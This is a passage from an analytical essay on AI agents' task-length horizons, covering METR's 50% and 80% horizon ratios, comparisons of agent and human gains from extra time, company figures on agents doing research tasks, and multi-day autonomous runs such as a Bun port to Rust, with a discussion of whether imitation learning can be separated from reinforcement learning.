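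A low ratio therefore means that success depends only weakly on task length, not simply that a model is unreliable. This weak dependence makes a model look bad on short tasks and good on long ones. People seem to have an even lower ratio. Ord estimates that k, the parameter that is 1 when the hazard rate is constant, is 0.37 for people, which implies that their 80% horizon is only about a twentieth as long as their 50% horizon.

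Differences between tasks explain much of this. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of them.

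Six failures in six attempts are more likely to come from something in the task that the agent can hardly ever do than from random slips. Random slips would let the agent succeed occasionally, even on a task with many steps. The obstacle could be a single step, in which case the number of steps isn't the main problem.

It is less clear why the ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Newer models may have improved most on the kinds of work they were trained on, including some long tasks, while certain short ones remained hard. But chance could have contributed a lot, because the original set had so few long tasks. The 80% horizons in the table also all lie in the range where Fithian finds that difficulty barely changes, so a small difference in success rates could change them a lot.

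The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has not kept falling in every measurement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. METR could establish only a lower bound of 16 hours for the model's 50% horizon, so the ratio is at most 0.25 and could be much lower.

### What people and models do with more time

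A success rate at a given task length doesn't measure how much an agent gains from working longer on the same problem. METR studied this gain in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which better work earns a higher score. Sixty-one experts worked on the tasks for eight hours at a time. METR compared their scores with those of AI agents at several time budgets. The agents could use a budget for repeated attempts and keep the best.

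With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as people. With eight hours, people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents quickly found a decent solution but gained less from additional time, as we would expect from systems that start with broad knowledge and learn little as they work. However, the 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the human figure was also the best of several eight-hour efforts and doesn't show what one expert could have learned in four days. The agents also dated from 2024, when horizons were well under an hour, so we can't infer from this result where people would overtake agents now.

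Gwern, a writer on AI, has observed that a model's success rate drops towards zero once a task is hard enough for it. People don't seem to have such a limit, since someone who can't do a task in 4 hours may still manage it in 48 or 96. People also fail at a step, repeat it many times, and eventually get it right almost every time, even if their earlier successes are millions of tokens' worth of experience in the past. Gwern doubts that attention over a context window could account for this.

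GPT-5's results agree with the part about models. Six attempts instead of one would raise its success on tasks of about two hours from roughly half to about two thirds, but it failed the other third repeatedly. People's success rate on METR's longest tasks was also higher than a constant hazard rate would predict. But Gwern's claim about 48 and 96 hours is an impression of how people work. People also give up on problems, and we tend to hear about those who don't. METR's human timings can't confirm the claim because METR computes task lengths from successful attempts only.

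One reader questioned whether the difference has much to do with continual learning. A person who improves quickly on a step may just be better at generalising from a few examples. If so, updating a model's weights as it works would not help much unless the model could also learn more from each example.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is that year's closest counterpart to RE-Bench, but it measures how people perform when working with AI. Participants all tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster, which is much like one of the RE-Bench tasks. Each had eight hours of their own working time, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

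This pilot compared how much two models helped people on one task. It is good evidence that the newer model helps more, but it doesn't give a new estimate of the point where people overtake models working alone. Comparing people with models would be harder today, because experts now normally use AI in this kind of research.

### Success on real research work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents do on the work their researchers give them. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises OpenAI's figures from November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

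We can fit METR's kind of curve to these numbers if we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.25 |
| November 2026 | 2 hours 21 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.12 |

This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest task in the data. Still, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved, which resembles METR's earlier pattern. This suggests that the falling ratio in METR's results was not just an accident of its task set.

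OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests the same explanation as GPT-5's results. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models and 29% at building environments for training and testing them. An average over such varied work can pass 50% long before it reaches 80%. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the trend doesn't come from a fixed test.

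Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend with a general index of AI capability gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

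Some of this gap comes from the two different ways of measuring task time. METR's times are for people new to a task, and Naam notes that specialists might be up to ten times faster. If they were ten times faster, the gap for OpenAI would still be about threefold. The extrapolation is also a guess about models that METR had not measured. What remains probably reflects the difference between tidy tasks and messy ones. METR says that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

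Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar result at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. She tried six models on tasks from the institute's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Long runs from 2026

Some systems have worked on single projects for days. What we can infer about learning from these runs depends on where the progress was stored, who could check it, and how much the system had to work out without being told.

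AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, with one engineer supervising. Any new agent could see the progress by reading the code. The work was also comparatively easy to check, because a port should behave like the original, so the same tests can run on both. The engineer could concentrate on what the tests missed.

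The agents still had to solve many engineering problems, since the two languages manage memory differently. But the original program already defined what the new one should do. Much of the work could also be divided, so the project was partly many medium-length tasks rather than one long one.

Dividing up a project works less well when the parts depend on understanding the whole. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay by a software developer, points out that a developer who finishes part of a project has not only written code but also understood the problem a little better, found a handy way to test something, or picked up a small hint that, together with 20 others, makes him rethink his approach. If a separate agent does that part and then discards its memory, the project loses everything but the code. Porting a program can succeed despite this loss because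 nobody needs to rethink what the program is for.

Epoch tests systems on open Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, with a limit of up to 72 hours per problem. There is no known solution for the system to follow, and a partial attempt leaves no working program that preserves its progress, so the system has to record what it has learned, such as lemmas and failed approaches, in notes. However, mathematicians can check a finished proof, and so can a program if the proof is in a formal language.

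The 72 hours measure how long the system runs, not how long the task would take a person, so they aren't a time horizon. A system could solve in an afternoon what would take a person months. The solution also might not require a new concept. *35 Thoughts* observes that models often solved very hard mathematics problems by recalling an obscure theorem or working through a long calculation. Either method would answer the question, but mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas they gain from it.

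In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to ordinary science by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

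Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Still, the authors were well placed to judge, and because their own papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. As in the Bun port, the agents could save code and experimental results in files. But here they also had to judge which results mattered and whether those results answered the question, and no test suite could correct them on that while they worked.

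OpenAI's September report on its own research covers many more tasks, though shorter ones. Its agents often succeeded on jobs of four to eight hours, but in over half of those successes a person had to intervene. A researcher who intervenes remembers things about the project that she never put in the prompt, so people's memory held some of the progress in these runs. She is also the one who notices that the work has gone wrong. A company that wants to know whether agents are useful can reasonably count these runs as successes, but the lower November figures are the relevant ones for judging what a model can do alone.

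The researchers also still supplied most of the new ideas. In interviews about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though models had helped carry them out. Some who work on the initial training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than an agent at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

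### Why these results don't isolate imitation

All the systems in these long runs were trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, so we can't tell from their successes how far imitation alone would get. Newsroom America's summary attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. METR has measured most of its time horizons on tasks that can be checked the same way, so its results are particularly likely to reflect reinforcement learning.

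It is equally hard to tell why a system fails. An agent may write a poor research paper because human text shows too little of how research is done, because nobody could reward good judgement automatically, or because the summary of its earlier work left something out. Training on longer projects isn't a simple remedy either. *35 Thoughts* estimates that a model learns roughly one bit from each attempt that ends in success or failure. That is workable when an attempt takes a few minutes, but on a month-long project the model would learn only about one bit a month.

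The oldest models in METR's data are closer to pure imitation than the later ones. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, and the trend begins with tasks of a few seconds. But GPT-2 was also far smaller than today's models and was trained on much less text, so its results mainly show what a weak imitator can do.

A better test would start from one large base model and train two copies of it. One would learn only from human demonstrations, including records of long projects with their mistakes, and the other would also learn from reward. Both would then attempt the same tasks, from minutes to weeks, with the same scaffold. Even this test wouldn't fully isolate the effect of reward, because text on the internet now includes a lot of writing by models trained by reward.
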